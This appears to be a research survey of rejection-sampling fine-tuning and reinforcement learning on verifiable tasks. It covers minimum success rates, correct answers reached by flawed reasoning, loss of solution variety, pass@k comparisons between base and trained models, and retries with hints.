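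Qu and colleagues directly compared fine-tuning with RL on hard problems. They had the base model complete the opening of a human solution, kept the completions that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned on the result. This raised the success rate from 0.57% to 5.1%, while ordinary RL reached 13.6% without human help. Running RL after this fine-tuning solved hardly any more of the hard problems than RL alone. The human openings may have hurt, because fine-tuning trained the model on text that it would rarely write itself.

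### Varying the start under filtered fine-tuning alone

The closest match to Clay and colleagues' experiment without RL is in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025). They trained small models from scratch to find the product of a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1. Some training answers were long, showing the multiplication one number at a time, and the rest gave only the final result. The models learned to multiply step by step but not to give the result directly, so their long answers were correct and their short ones were right about half the time. They wrote long answers at the same rate, p, as in their training data.

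One round of STaR keeps all the long answers and half the short ones. The share of long answers in the next model's training data is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

This doubles the odds of a long answer, p/(1 − p), in every round. Once p passes one third, the model's most likely output is a long answer, and its accuracy when it always picks the most likely token jumps from 50% to 100%. Reaching that point takes 6 rounds from p = 1% and 13 rounds from p = 0.01%.

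Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified model and a checker that examines every step. Training succeeds in a reasonable number of steps unless long answers become exponentially rarer as the list grows. But the number of samples needed in each round still depends on 1/p, because the model can only learn long answers from a batch that includes some. In their experiments, STaR became unstable when it sampled at a high temperature and the checker examined only the final answer.

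In this task, at least half the final answers are correct even at the start, but the correct method is rare. Multiplying long numbers is a better test of rare success, because a short guess is almost never right. The multiplication experiment then trained the models with RL instead of STaR. Before RL, choosing the most likely token at each step gave almost no correct answers, even when a quarter of the training answers were long, yet RL raised accuracy to about 100%. Some of these models already got about a quarter of their answers right under random sampling, but STaR would have missed this skill because it usually takes only the most likely output.

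In the hardest case, where the numbers had seven digits and 10% of the answers were long, none of three models learned the long method during 38 GPU-hours of pre-training, so RL had no correct answers to reinforce.

Filtered fine-tuning has also worked on practical tasks where the model's initial success rate was fairly low. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) started with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that fixed about 11% of the software bugs in a standard benchmark.

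In the same paper, ten runs per training task produced 6,548 successful attempts. One pass of SFT on these attempts raised the success rate to about 20%. The model's main weakness had been formatting commands badly, which is easier to correct than a missing skill.

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) reports a smaller gain on simulated scientific experiments. Several rounds of training, mostly on its own successes, raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 9.0% to 14.8%, again partly through better formatting. Lorup added easier levels to the training set so that small models would have some first successes, and also included a limited share of solutions from another model.

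### Is there a minimum success rate?

The experiments don't show a single starting success rate below which training fails. In Clay and colleagues' two pass-or-fail tasks, the rate rose from 3.5% to 99.9% on the film quote, but only from 3.9% to 10.2% on the mathematics problem. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, RL reached 13.6% from a start of just 0.57%.

The expected number of correct samples is a better guide than the success rate alone, because it also depends on how many samples are drawn. With 768 samples per step, a success rate of 3.5% gives about 27 correct samples per step, 0.5% gives about 4, and 0.01% gives about one every 13 steps. Drawing more samples can therefore make up for a lower success rate, unless the rate is zero or too low for any realistic number of samples.

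Many correct samples on easy questions help with hard ones only if what they teach transfers. In the runs with the wrong easy graphs, the model had plenty of correct samples but learned nothing about the hard graphs. With the right easy graphs, it learned to solve hard questions for which it had produced no correct samples at the start.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports an apparent exception on nine-piece jigsaw puzzles. GPT-4o and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test puzzles and placed individual pieces about as well as chance, which is one in nine. After ten passes of GRPO over the training puzzles, Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters solved 66% and 75%. Pure guessing would place all nine pieces correctly only once in 362,880 attempts on average, so it would rarely have earned a pass-or-fail reward.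 The smaller models must therefore have had either partial credit or some initial skill to build on.

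## Correct answers reached by wrong reasoning

Extra samples with correct answers help only if their reasoning is sound. A false positive is an output that passes the checker although its reasoning is wrong. On the bakery question, a model could write "6 × 4 = 24, and 24 + 4 = 28". Because 28 matches the answer key, SFT would make the model more likely to reason this way.

Zelikman and colleagues give examples from STaR. One question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking up. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree. Another question asks where people can gain knowledge other than from school or text, and the model gave the expected answer, "meeting", without any argument.

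### Why false positives take over when success is rare

Let a be the probability that a sampled solution is sound, and e the probability that an unsound solution passes anyway. If the checker accepts every sound solution, the success rate is

p = a + (1 − a)e,

and by Bayes' rule the share of passing solutions that are sound is

a / (a + (1 − a)e).

On five-choice questions, a guess is right 20% of the time, so e = 0.2. If a model truly solves 60% of the questions, its measured success rate p is 0.68, and 0.60/0.68, or 88%, of the kept solutions are sound. If it truly solves 2%, p is 0.216, which seems high enough to supply plenty of training data, but only 0.02/0.216, or 9%, of the kept solutions are sound.

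Suppose a model solves a fraction a of questions by sound reasoning, and its unsound solutions reach the correct answer with probability e. When a is small, the ratio of sound to unsound solutions in the kept set is roughly a/e. A low success rate therefore spoils the data only if it is low compared with e. With e = 0.001, a model that soundly solves 2% of questions still produces a kept set that is about 95% sound.

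*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that drawing more samples doesn't change the share of false positives among the passing solutions to any one question, but does bring harder questions into the dataset. Suppose e = 0.02, half the questions have a = 0.6, the other half have a = 0.001, and the developer keeps one passing solution per question. With one sample per question, about 4% of the kept solutions are false positives. With 64 samples, about 41% are, because three-quarters of the hard questions now contribute a solution and 95% of those solutions are false positives. A cap on solutions per question therefore gives false positives more weight, since without it the share would stay near 4%.

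By the same argument, a measured pass rate no higher than e is a rough warning sign, because the best estimate of a is then zero. For example, guessing alone would produce, on average, one correct answer in five attempts at a five-choice question.

### How easily a wrong solution passes

The table applies the formula to several types of answer, assuming that a model without a sound solution guesses blindly unless otherwise noted.

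| Type of answer | Chance that a wrong solution passes | Sound share if the model truly solves 60% | Sound share if it truly solves 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 75% | 4% |
| Five choices, guessing by similarity of meaning | 30% | 83% | 6% |
| Five choices | 20% | 88% | 9% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 95% |
| Formal proof | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Zelikman and colleagues note that simple heuristics can reach about 30% accuracy on CommonsenseQA without any reasoning. They also warn that yes-or-no questions yield many poor explanations.

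Estimates that treat wrong reasoning as a blind guess are too optimistic for numerical answers, because wrong reasoning often does better than that. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the false positives of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into six types in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. Some solutions generalized from a few cases, assumed a convenient claim that happened to be true, or ignored a condition such as not dividing by zero. Others contained an error that didn't affect the answer, or worked by numerical coincidence, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In the last type, called miracle steps, the correct result appears suddenly after a derivation that doesn't lead to it.

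To investigate the miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model give only a final answer and looked at its top 64 candidates. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, one of the benchmarks, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one only about 6% of the time. The candidates included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other false positives. They suspect that the model had memorized some answers during pre-training, though the evidence is only a correlation. Developers who train on widely published problems could face the same difficulty.

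A wrong program is more likely to pass its unit tests when there are few of them. A program that fails on 5% of inputs passes eight random tests 66% of the time, but a hundred random tests only 0.6% of the time. Tests written by a model may catch fewer wrong programs than the same number of random tests. In *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025), a dataset of programming problems, a Qwen model wrote ten tests for each solution, and many solutions passed them all. *OpenCodeInstruct* attributes this to models, which tend to treat their own solutions as correct.

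Formal proofs avoid false positives, but Wang, Yang and colleagues note in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that translating ordinary mathematics into a formal language is still a significant challenge. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof may prove the wrong statement.

### Why higher temperatures hurt STaR

STaR takes only one solution per question. Zelikman and colleagues tried to get more correct answers by drawing several samples at higher temperatures, such as 0.5 and 0.7, but this produced worse models. Higher temperatures made correct answers much more likely to come with incorrect reasoning, and training on that reasoning prevented the model from generalizing. In arithmetic, the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

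Guessing explains many of the correct answers that models reach by wrong reasoning on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random ten times on a five-choice question will be correct at least once 89% of the time, compared with only 1% of the time when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

The arithmetic result is more surprising, because wrong reasoning was extremely unlikely to produce a correct sum. But GPT-J initially got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, so even rare cases of wrong reasoning producing a correct sum could have made up a large share of its correct answers. Each new model then generated the training data for the next round, which could have made the problem worse.

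Later methods have sampled successfully at similar temperatures. Singh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for ReST-EM. Their PaLM 2 model could solve about two-thirds of the MATH training questions at least once in 32 attempts. The final answers were also hard to guess, and programs had to pass tests. Sampling only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step ruled out the strangest continuations. ReST-EM ran for at most three rounds, compared with STaR's 36 on GSM8K, so errors had less time to build up.

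In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) also drew multiple samples per question, 16 in each of three rounds. For grade-school mathematics, they first fine-tuned the model on human solutions and kept these in the training data throughout, so the model always had some sound reasoning to imitate.

Neither paper tested these differences one at a time. The Bayes calculation suggests that a higher rate of real success and harder-to-guess answers matter most. A temperature of 0.7 can therefore work well for one model and task and badly for another.

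### How often kept solutions are wrong

Rao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B attempt each mathematics problem up to eight times. Three people with mathematics PhDs then read 100 solutions with correct final answers from each of three difficulty groups. Two language models judged larger samples.

| When the first correct answer appeared | Flawed, according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B |
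|---|---|---|---|
| In the first two attempts | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| In attempts 3 to 4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| In attempts 5 to 8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The share of flawed solutions rises as correct answers become rarer, as the formula predicts. The 28% on the easiest group probably includes many solutions with gaps in the argument as well as lucky guesses, since the instructions for the model judges, at least, counted an unjustified jump as a failure.

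Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *FAPO* that 20% to 40% of correct solutions from three models contained flawed reasoning. The rates were highest on questions that the model rarely answered correctly. A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the solutions, so these figures are less reliable than figures from human judges. Wang and colleagues checked solutions by hand and also found more of these false positives on harder benchmarks. On AIME, a specialized mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower false-positive rate than a general Llama model with 70 billion. The Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

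For some questions, every kept solution has flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that their small Qwen3 model answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Rejection sampling would have treated all these questions as solved.

False positives also make pass@k misleading at large k. After RL that rewarded only final answers, the same model had a pass@1024 of about 58% on AIME 2024. The figure fell to 26.7% when Mang and colleagues also required sound reasoning, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who checked only final answers would greatly overestimate how many problems could supply good training data.

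### What false positives do to the trained model

Most recent measurements of the harm come from RL or preference training, so they are only indirect evidence about filtered SFT. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL and found that about 30% of its solutions with correct answers still had flawed reasoning, even as its accuracy rose. Scoring flawed solutions as failures slowed progress at first but led to higher accuracy on AIME 2024. They conclude that flawed solutions help a model while it can't yet produce sound ones, but hold it back later.

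The FAPO method scores sound solutions as 1, solutions that reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning as 0, and wrong solutions as −1. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score, so flawed solutions become more likely while wrong solutions outnumber sound ones, and less likely once the reverse is true. With SFT, a developer could try something similar by allowing flawed solutions in early rounds and removing them later.

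Rao and colleagues found mixed evidence that lucky solutions, which reach the correct answer by wrong reasoning, harm training. They used preference training on pairs of passing and failing solutions. For Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the number of samples per question from 2 to 16 tripled the number of pairs but lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 21.7% to 20.7%. They attribute this drop to lucky solutions. But when they fixed the number of pairs at 5,000, the score was 21.3% or 21.4% regardless of the number of samples. For Qwen3-4B, taking more samples per question raised the score from 56.7% to 57.8%.

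They also replaced 20% of the answers in the key with 0. With 16 samples per question, the model produced solutions matching a false 0 in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% with two samples. Yet after four rounds, the model trained with 16 samples scored 19.1%, while the one trained with two scored 12.7%. Taking more samples added more bad data, but it also produced about four times as many training pairs, and having too few pairs seems to have hurt more than the bad data did.

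Mang and colleagues found a much larger effect when they replaced the answer-only reward with a score for the whole solution. Pass@1024 on AIME 2024, counting only sound solutions, rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell by 71%. Removing false positives may not explain the whole gain, because the training also drew on the knowledge of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the scoring guide for each problem.

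*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) provides more direct evidence from programming. It introduces a method for generating better tests, and its experiments showed that test quality matters greatly for both rejection sampling and RL.

### Better checks and what they cost

A step-level checker looks for errors in the reasoning. Its main drawback when correct samples are scarce is that it also rejects some sound solutions. Suppose a model answers five-choice questions, truly solving 2% and guessing at random on the rest. Of 10,000 samples, about 200 sound solutions and 1,960 lucky ones reach the correct answer. If the checker removes 90% of the lucky solutions and wrongly rejects 20% of the sound ones, 160 sound solutions and 196 lucky ones remain. The dataset is then only 45% sound, and replacing the lost sound solutions takes 25% more sampling. For a model that truly solves 60%, the same checker leaves a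 dataset that is 98% sound.

Real checkers are often less accurate than this. Ding and colleagues found that many models were too strict and objected to trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. Qwen3-32B was better but too slow to use during RL, so they trained a 4-billion-parameter checker on its judgements. Because a checker that only answers "flawed" or "sound" can be right by luck, they also scored theirs on how close the step it picked was to the one containing the first error.

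Mang and colleagues gave their checker a separate scoring guide for each problem. This takes one call to Gemini per problem, while having Gemini score every step of ten solutions would take about 200. The checker detected false positives better than two alternatives, but 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks to were still flawed.

Hosseini and colleagues trained a checker on the model's own right and wrong solutions, which avoids the need for a stronger model, and used it to choose among answers at test time. But they labeled the solutions using final answers and unit tests, so solutions that were right by luck counted as correct. These labels do little to teach the checker to tell luck from sound reasoning.

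Unit tests can be improved without rejecting sound programs, but someone has to supply difficult inputs and their correct outputs. For an unsolved problem with no reference program, getting those outputs may be as hard as solving the problem.

Developers can also look for agreement between solutions. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* favours questions on which all four of the model's samples reach the same answer, to guard against lucky guesses. This mainly selects easier questions. Suppose a developer required four correct answers out of four on five-choice questions. A question that the model solves 60% of the time, and otherwise guesses, would qualify 21% of the time, compared with 0.2% for one that it solves 2% of the time. The filter would remove most lucky answers, but also almost all the hard questions.

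*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) compares individual steps instead of final answers. Its method needs many solutions to each question, which it combines by keeping the steps that many of them share and removing the unusual ones. This assumes that most solutions don't contain the same error. When correctly reasoned solutions are rare, the shared steps may well be wrong.

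## Loss of variety, and whether the method can teach anything new

Even when every kept solution is sound, repeated rounds can leave a model with fewer kinds of solution. Suppose a model answers a question correctly by method A in 20% of samples and by method B in 5%. Filtering would keep this ratio if samples were unlimited, but eight samples have a 56% chance of including A without B and only a 7% chance of including B without A. Fine-tuning on A alone makes B rarer, so the next batch is even less likely to include it. STaR takes only the model's most likely solution, which would rarely be B.

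Easy questions also dominate the data, and this imbalance can grow from round to round. Capping the number of solutions per question doesn't help with questions that have no correct solutions.

*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) calls this process tail narrowing, after the rare outputs in the tail of a probability distribution. The researchers compared models' filtered solutions with the reference solutions in the original training set. On MATH, the models' solutions covered a smaller share of difficult problems and were generally shorter. They also had lower perplexity, meaning that Llama 3 8B gave their tokens higher probabilities on average.

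The same researchers ran the loop on GSM8K with four older models. With one or two samples per question, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B ended up worse than after ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solutions. With more samples, accuracy rose at first but stopped improving after the third round. Adding a reference solution for every question the model had failed raised accuracy at each number of samples. Part of that gain may come from new information in those solutions rather than from a better balance of easy and hard questions.

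Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss of variety over nine rounds of training in *B-STAR*. They trained Mistral 7B on MATH with 32 samples per question, starting each round from the previous round's model. Accuracy with one attempt rose more and more slowly, while the share of distinct equations among the correct solutions fell sharply. The chance of finding several different correct solutions in one batch rose at first and then declined. Pass@k fell back almost to the level of a model fine-tuned only on the original solutions.

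Better filtering prevented some of the loss of variety. When Zeng and colleagues combined the answer check with a second model's score for each reasoning step, variety stopped falling. Their full method, B-STaR, also adjusts the sampling temperature and score threshold between rounds, and its pass@32 kept improving.

### What the filter discards

Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, examined the wrong solutions that the filter normally removes. They sampled Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's solutions to a large set of mathematics problems. The model was almost always right on about 40% of the problems and almost always wrong on about 18%. Among the rest, harder problems tended to produce a wider range of wrong answers. But on some hard problems the model gave nearly the same wrong answer whenever it failed, which suggests a systematic misunderstanding, and on some easy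 problems its rare wrong answers were all different.

TrajFusion builds each training example from several wrong solutions followed by a correct one, with a short prompt to reconsider after each wrong solution. It includes more wrong solutions when they are frequent and varied. With 15,000 examples, Llama 3 8B averaged 34.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% when trained on correct solutions only. With 100,000 examples, the gain was about three points. When the wrong solutions had different final answers, the model scored 43.2% on MATH, compared with 40.7% when the same number of wrong solutions all shared the most common wrong answer.

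This is distillation, with Qwen as the teacher. The fused examples are also longer, which may explain some of the gain. Deng and colleagues left out questions with no correct sample, so the method doesn't help where correct answers are rarest.

Showing a model mistakes and their corrections doesn't necessarily teach it to correct its own. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer MATH problems and then try to improve each answer. Their STaR baseline ran for three rounds and kept only the cases where a wrong first answer became right. A second version also kept cases where both answers were right.

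| | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Plain STaR trained the model only on successful corrections, yet the model corrected barely more wrong answers than before and changed more right answers to wrong ones. It also edited less, often changing nothing, whereas the base model sometimes rewrote large parts of its first attempt. Adding examples in which both the first and second answers were right prevented most of the damage, mainly because the model then left its answers unchanged.

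A possible reason is that a corrected solution repeats much of the first attempt, so copying that attempt already gives a low loss. Kumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on stored corrections made a model better at fixing the base model's old mistakes but worse at fixing its own new ones. RL on both attempts, with a bonus for improving the answer, worked much better. With RL, the change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second was 15.6 points higher than the base model's. Since RL also used only the model's own outputs, a lack of outside examples can't explain why STaR failed.

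### The argument that nothing new is learned

A simple argument suggests that rejection sampling fine-tuning can never teach a model anything:

1. Every training example is an output sampled from the model.
2. The filter only selects among these outputs.
3. Fine-tuning only makes the selected outputs more likely.
4. Therefore, the model learns nothing new.

The first premise, that the training answers are sampled from the model, is true of a single round without hints, human solutions or another model's outputs. Over several rounds, however, the model changes. The third round samples from a model that has already been trained twice, and its correct outputs may have been practically impossible for the base model. In STaR, for example, GPT-J progressed from short sums to longer ones.

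The premise also implies less than it seems to, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text. Even an untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce any given 200-token proof with a probability of about one in 10⁹⁴⁰. In that sense every proof is "already in" every network, but nobody would say that the untrained network can prove theorems. The method depends on correct outputs being probable enough to appear in a realistic number of samples.

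Selecting correct outputs adds information from outside the model, even though the filter writes no text. If 1% of a model's outputs are correct, knowing that a particular output is correct narrows the possibilities by a factor of 100, which is about 6.6 bits of information. The model may have been unable to distinguish that output from the incorrect ones.

The third premise is false because all of a model's outputs depend on the same weights, so making one solution more likely changes the answers to other questions too. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a small puzzle world. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. There are nine such rules, with different obstacles and tools. When RL taught the model to switch tools after repeated failures, the model nearly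 always learned this for all nine rules at once. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

That experiment used RL on very small models. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) also tests filtered fine-tuning. A small model first learned the rules of an invented grammar one step at a time, such as "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single target letter within 256 tokens. The checker tested only the format and the final letter.

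Both RL and rejection sampling fine-tuning led the model to combine rules into valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts had never appeared as single steps in pre-training. So a model can learn a new procedure from its own filtered outputs, provided it first produces the procedure by chance.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning improved faster than RL at first, then levelled off while RL kept improving. Many of the fine-tuned model's shortcuts were invalid. If a successful solution contains a wrong step, fine-tuning trains the model to repeat that step along with the rest. RL also learns from failed attempts at the same question, so a step that appears more often in failures than in successes becomes less likely.

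On the two hardest levels, the pre-trained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the RL model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. The problems were hard partly because solving them one rule at a time would have exceeded the token limit. RL therefore taught the model a shorter way to solve problems that it might have solved with a higher limit. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits.

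### When base models overtake trained ones

Most of the evidence on whether real models learn anything new comes from RL. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions using up to 1,024 samples per question. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and ran smaller tests on programming and problems that include images.

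The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

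Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. They tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
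| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. Further training added little to pass@1 and lowered pass@256. On MATH500, models trained with six different RL algorithms all scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the base model at pass@256. These results therefore support a warning about long training on a small set of questions better than they support the paper's broader conclusion that RL can't take a model beyond its base.

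The RL model's less random output explains only part of the loss. When its temperature was raised until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. By contrast, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k.

### What pass@k can show

At large k, pass@k mostly measures the share of questions that a model can answer at least occasionally. Suppose a base model answers each of 100 questions correctly 1% of the time. After training, it answers 80 of them correctly 90% of the time and never answers the other 20 correctly. Pass@1 rises from 1% to 72%, while pass@256 falls from 92% to 80%. Most users would prefer the trained model, but the base model could supply training data for more questions.

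A question can also drop out of the count without becoming impossible, for example because its success rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%.

Lucky answers also inflate pass@k at large k, probably more for base models, whose wrong answers tend to be more varied. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions that each model had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 questions had at least one soundly reasoned solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL model. On AIME 2024, it was five of six for the base model and four of six for the RL model. These samples are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and a program is much less likely to pass its tests by luck.

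*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers an explanation of the crossover. In its mathematical model, an AI system chooses among a fixed set of strategies, and training can only change how often it uses each one. Suppose strategy A is the only way to solve 80% of the questions, strategy B is the only way to solve the rest, and each always works on its own questions. Increasing the use of A from 60% to 95% of attempts, with B used for the rest, raises pass@1 from 56% to 77% but lowers pass@10 from 99.9% to 88%.

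Liu proves that when each strategy is the only one that works on some questions, every gain in pass@1 makes some question harder. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every question, training can shift towards it without making any question harder. Liu concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but this follows from the model's assumptions, which leave out new strategies and better execution of old ones. The grammar experiment did produce new procedures.

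ReST-EM is the most direct test of pass@k after filtered fine-tuning, and its fine-tuned PaLM 2-L stayed ahead of the base model at every k that Singh and colleagues tested. The lead was typically largest at k = 1, so the base model could still overtake it at some larger k. The fine-tuned model also did better when the most common answer among 64 samples was used, scoring 48.8% on MATH compared with 44.0% for the base model.

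ReST-EM may have protected variety by using few rounds, restarting from the base model and capping the number of solutions per question. Nobody has tested which of these mattered, and PaLM 2 also differs from the models Yue and colleagues used.

### Later and longer training

Newer results are mixed. Verma trained Qwen3-14B with RL and found that pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model answered correctly only after RL. The base model's most likely answer to each had been wrong, but it solved all 29 within 64 samples.

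*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the opposite result for a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of programs. After RL, the model solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 samples, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. The RL model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved. The gap shrank as the number of samples increased, but the fine-tuned model still solved a smaller share of the problems with 256 samples than the RL model did with 8.

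Some researchers have argued that RL can take a model beyond its base if training lasts long enough. The best-known example is ProRL, a recipe with thousands of RL steps. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested its successor, ProRL v2, along with 19 other released RL models. Each had started from a model that already wrote long reasoning. With eight samples per problem, Yang divided each gain in accuracy into three parts:

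- **Finishing** is the gain from reaching an answer before the token limit.
- **Reliability** is the gain from being right more often after finishing.
- **Reach** is the gain from problems that the starting model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the same figure with the two models swapped.

Solving problems beyond the starting model's reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four physics and mathematics test sets. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and confirmed that result for just 3.5% of them. In many of the other cases, the starting model solved the problem when it had more attempts. When ProRL v2 was tested on physics at the token limit used in training, its whole gain came from finishing more answers within that limit. Across all the models, the length of training had almost no relation to how many new problems a model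 could solve consistently.

This is strong evidence about these recipes but weaker evidence about RL in general. The starting models had already learned from stronger models' solutions, so they may have had less left to discover. Physics also made up little of the training data for most of them.

More steps alone may not be enough. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL v2 stopped improving after 3,000 steps and then got worse with further training of the same kind. Drawing many more samples per question restarted its progress. (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at large k from a staged curriculum.)

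### Predicting the gain from the base model

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the disagreement comes partly from comparing base models in different states. Qu proposes measuring two things before training. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution in a realistic number of samples. Primitive coverage is how well it performs each necessary step when someone tells it which step to take.

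If a model knows the steps of a solution and often combines them correctly, reinforcement learning (RL) should mainly make its existing solutions more reliable. If it knows the steps but rarely combines them, RL may teach it the combination, as long as a few attempts succeed. If it doesn't know one of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem combined two to four operations and used both kinds. The table shows four versions of Qwen3-1.7B that differed only in their fine-tuning before RL:

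| Fine-tuning before RL | Pass@1 before and after RL | Pass@64 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The second version performed each operation almost perfectly, but RL taught it nothing because it never combined them correctly. A hundred examples of combined operations were enough for RL to raise pass@64 as well as pass@1, so the trained model solved problems that its starting model had missed in 64 attempts. The last version started with far more correct solutions and improved mostly in pass@1, as in the studies where base models catch up.

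Gemma 3 1B was an exception. After learning the two operations separately, it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each, yet RL raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. This was possible because, before RL, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once. Developers should therefore check whether a model can already solve some of the questions they plan to train on, not only those in a test set.

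Primitive coverage was a worse predictor. Some models failed the second operation almost every time on its own but used it correctly inside longer solutions, and RL improved these models. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage predicts anything that full-solution support doesn't. The experiments also cover only small models and one artificial task.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues predict more exactly whether an RL run on their puzzles will teach the model to switch to the alternative tool. They use the base model to calculate how many groups of attempts over the whole run should contain at least one success with that tool. Runs with an expected count of about 10 had a one-in-ten chance of learning to switch, those with 35 had an even chance, and those with 80 had a nine-in-ten chance. Learning rates, optimizers and model sizes changed these thresholds, but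 the count still predicted success.

The count also separates behaviour that cannot be learned from behaviour that needs more sampling. At one level of rarity, no run with the normal budget learned to switch. With four or eight times the budget, the formula predicted that about 15 of 20 runs would succeed, and 15 did.

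## Second attempts with added information

Besides drawing more samples, a developer can get correct answers by retrying a failed question with extra information in the prompt. The developer keeps the new output if it passes the checker, then trains the model to produce it from the question alone. If a model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 ordinary attempts but once in ten attempts with a hint, ten hinted attempts yield as many correct outputs on average as 10,000 ordinary ones.

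On the bakery question, the hint could take several forms:

| Extra information | Example | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | "The answer is 28." | An answer key |
| The opening of a solution | "50 − 8 = 42 rolls left." | A full solution |
| A plan | "Subtract the discarded rolls, then count the bags." | A full solution |
| Earlier wrong answers | "32 and 168 are wrong." | A checker |
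| A failed attempt and the verdict on it | The whole attempt, then "This is not correct." | A checker |

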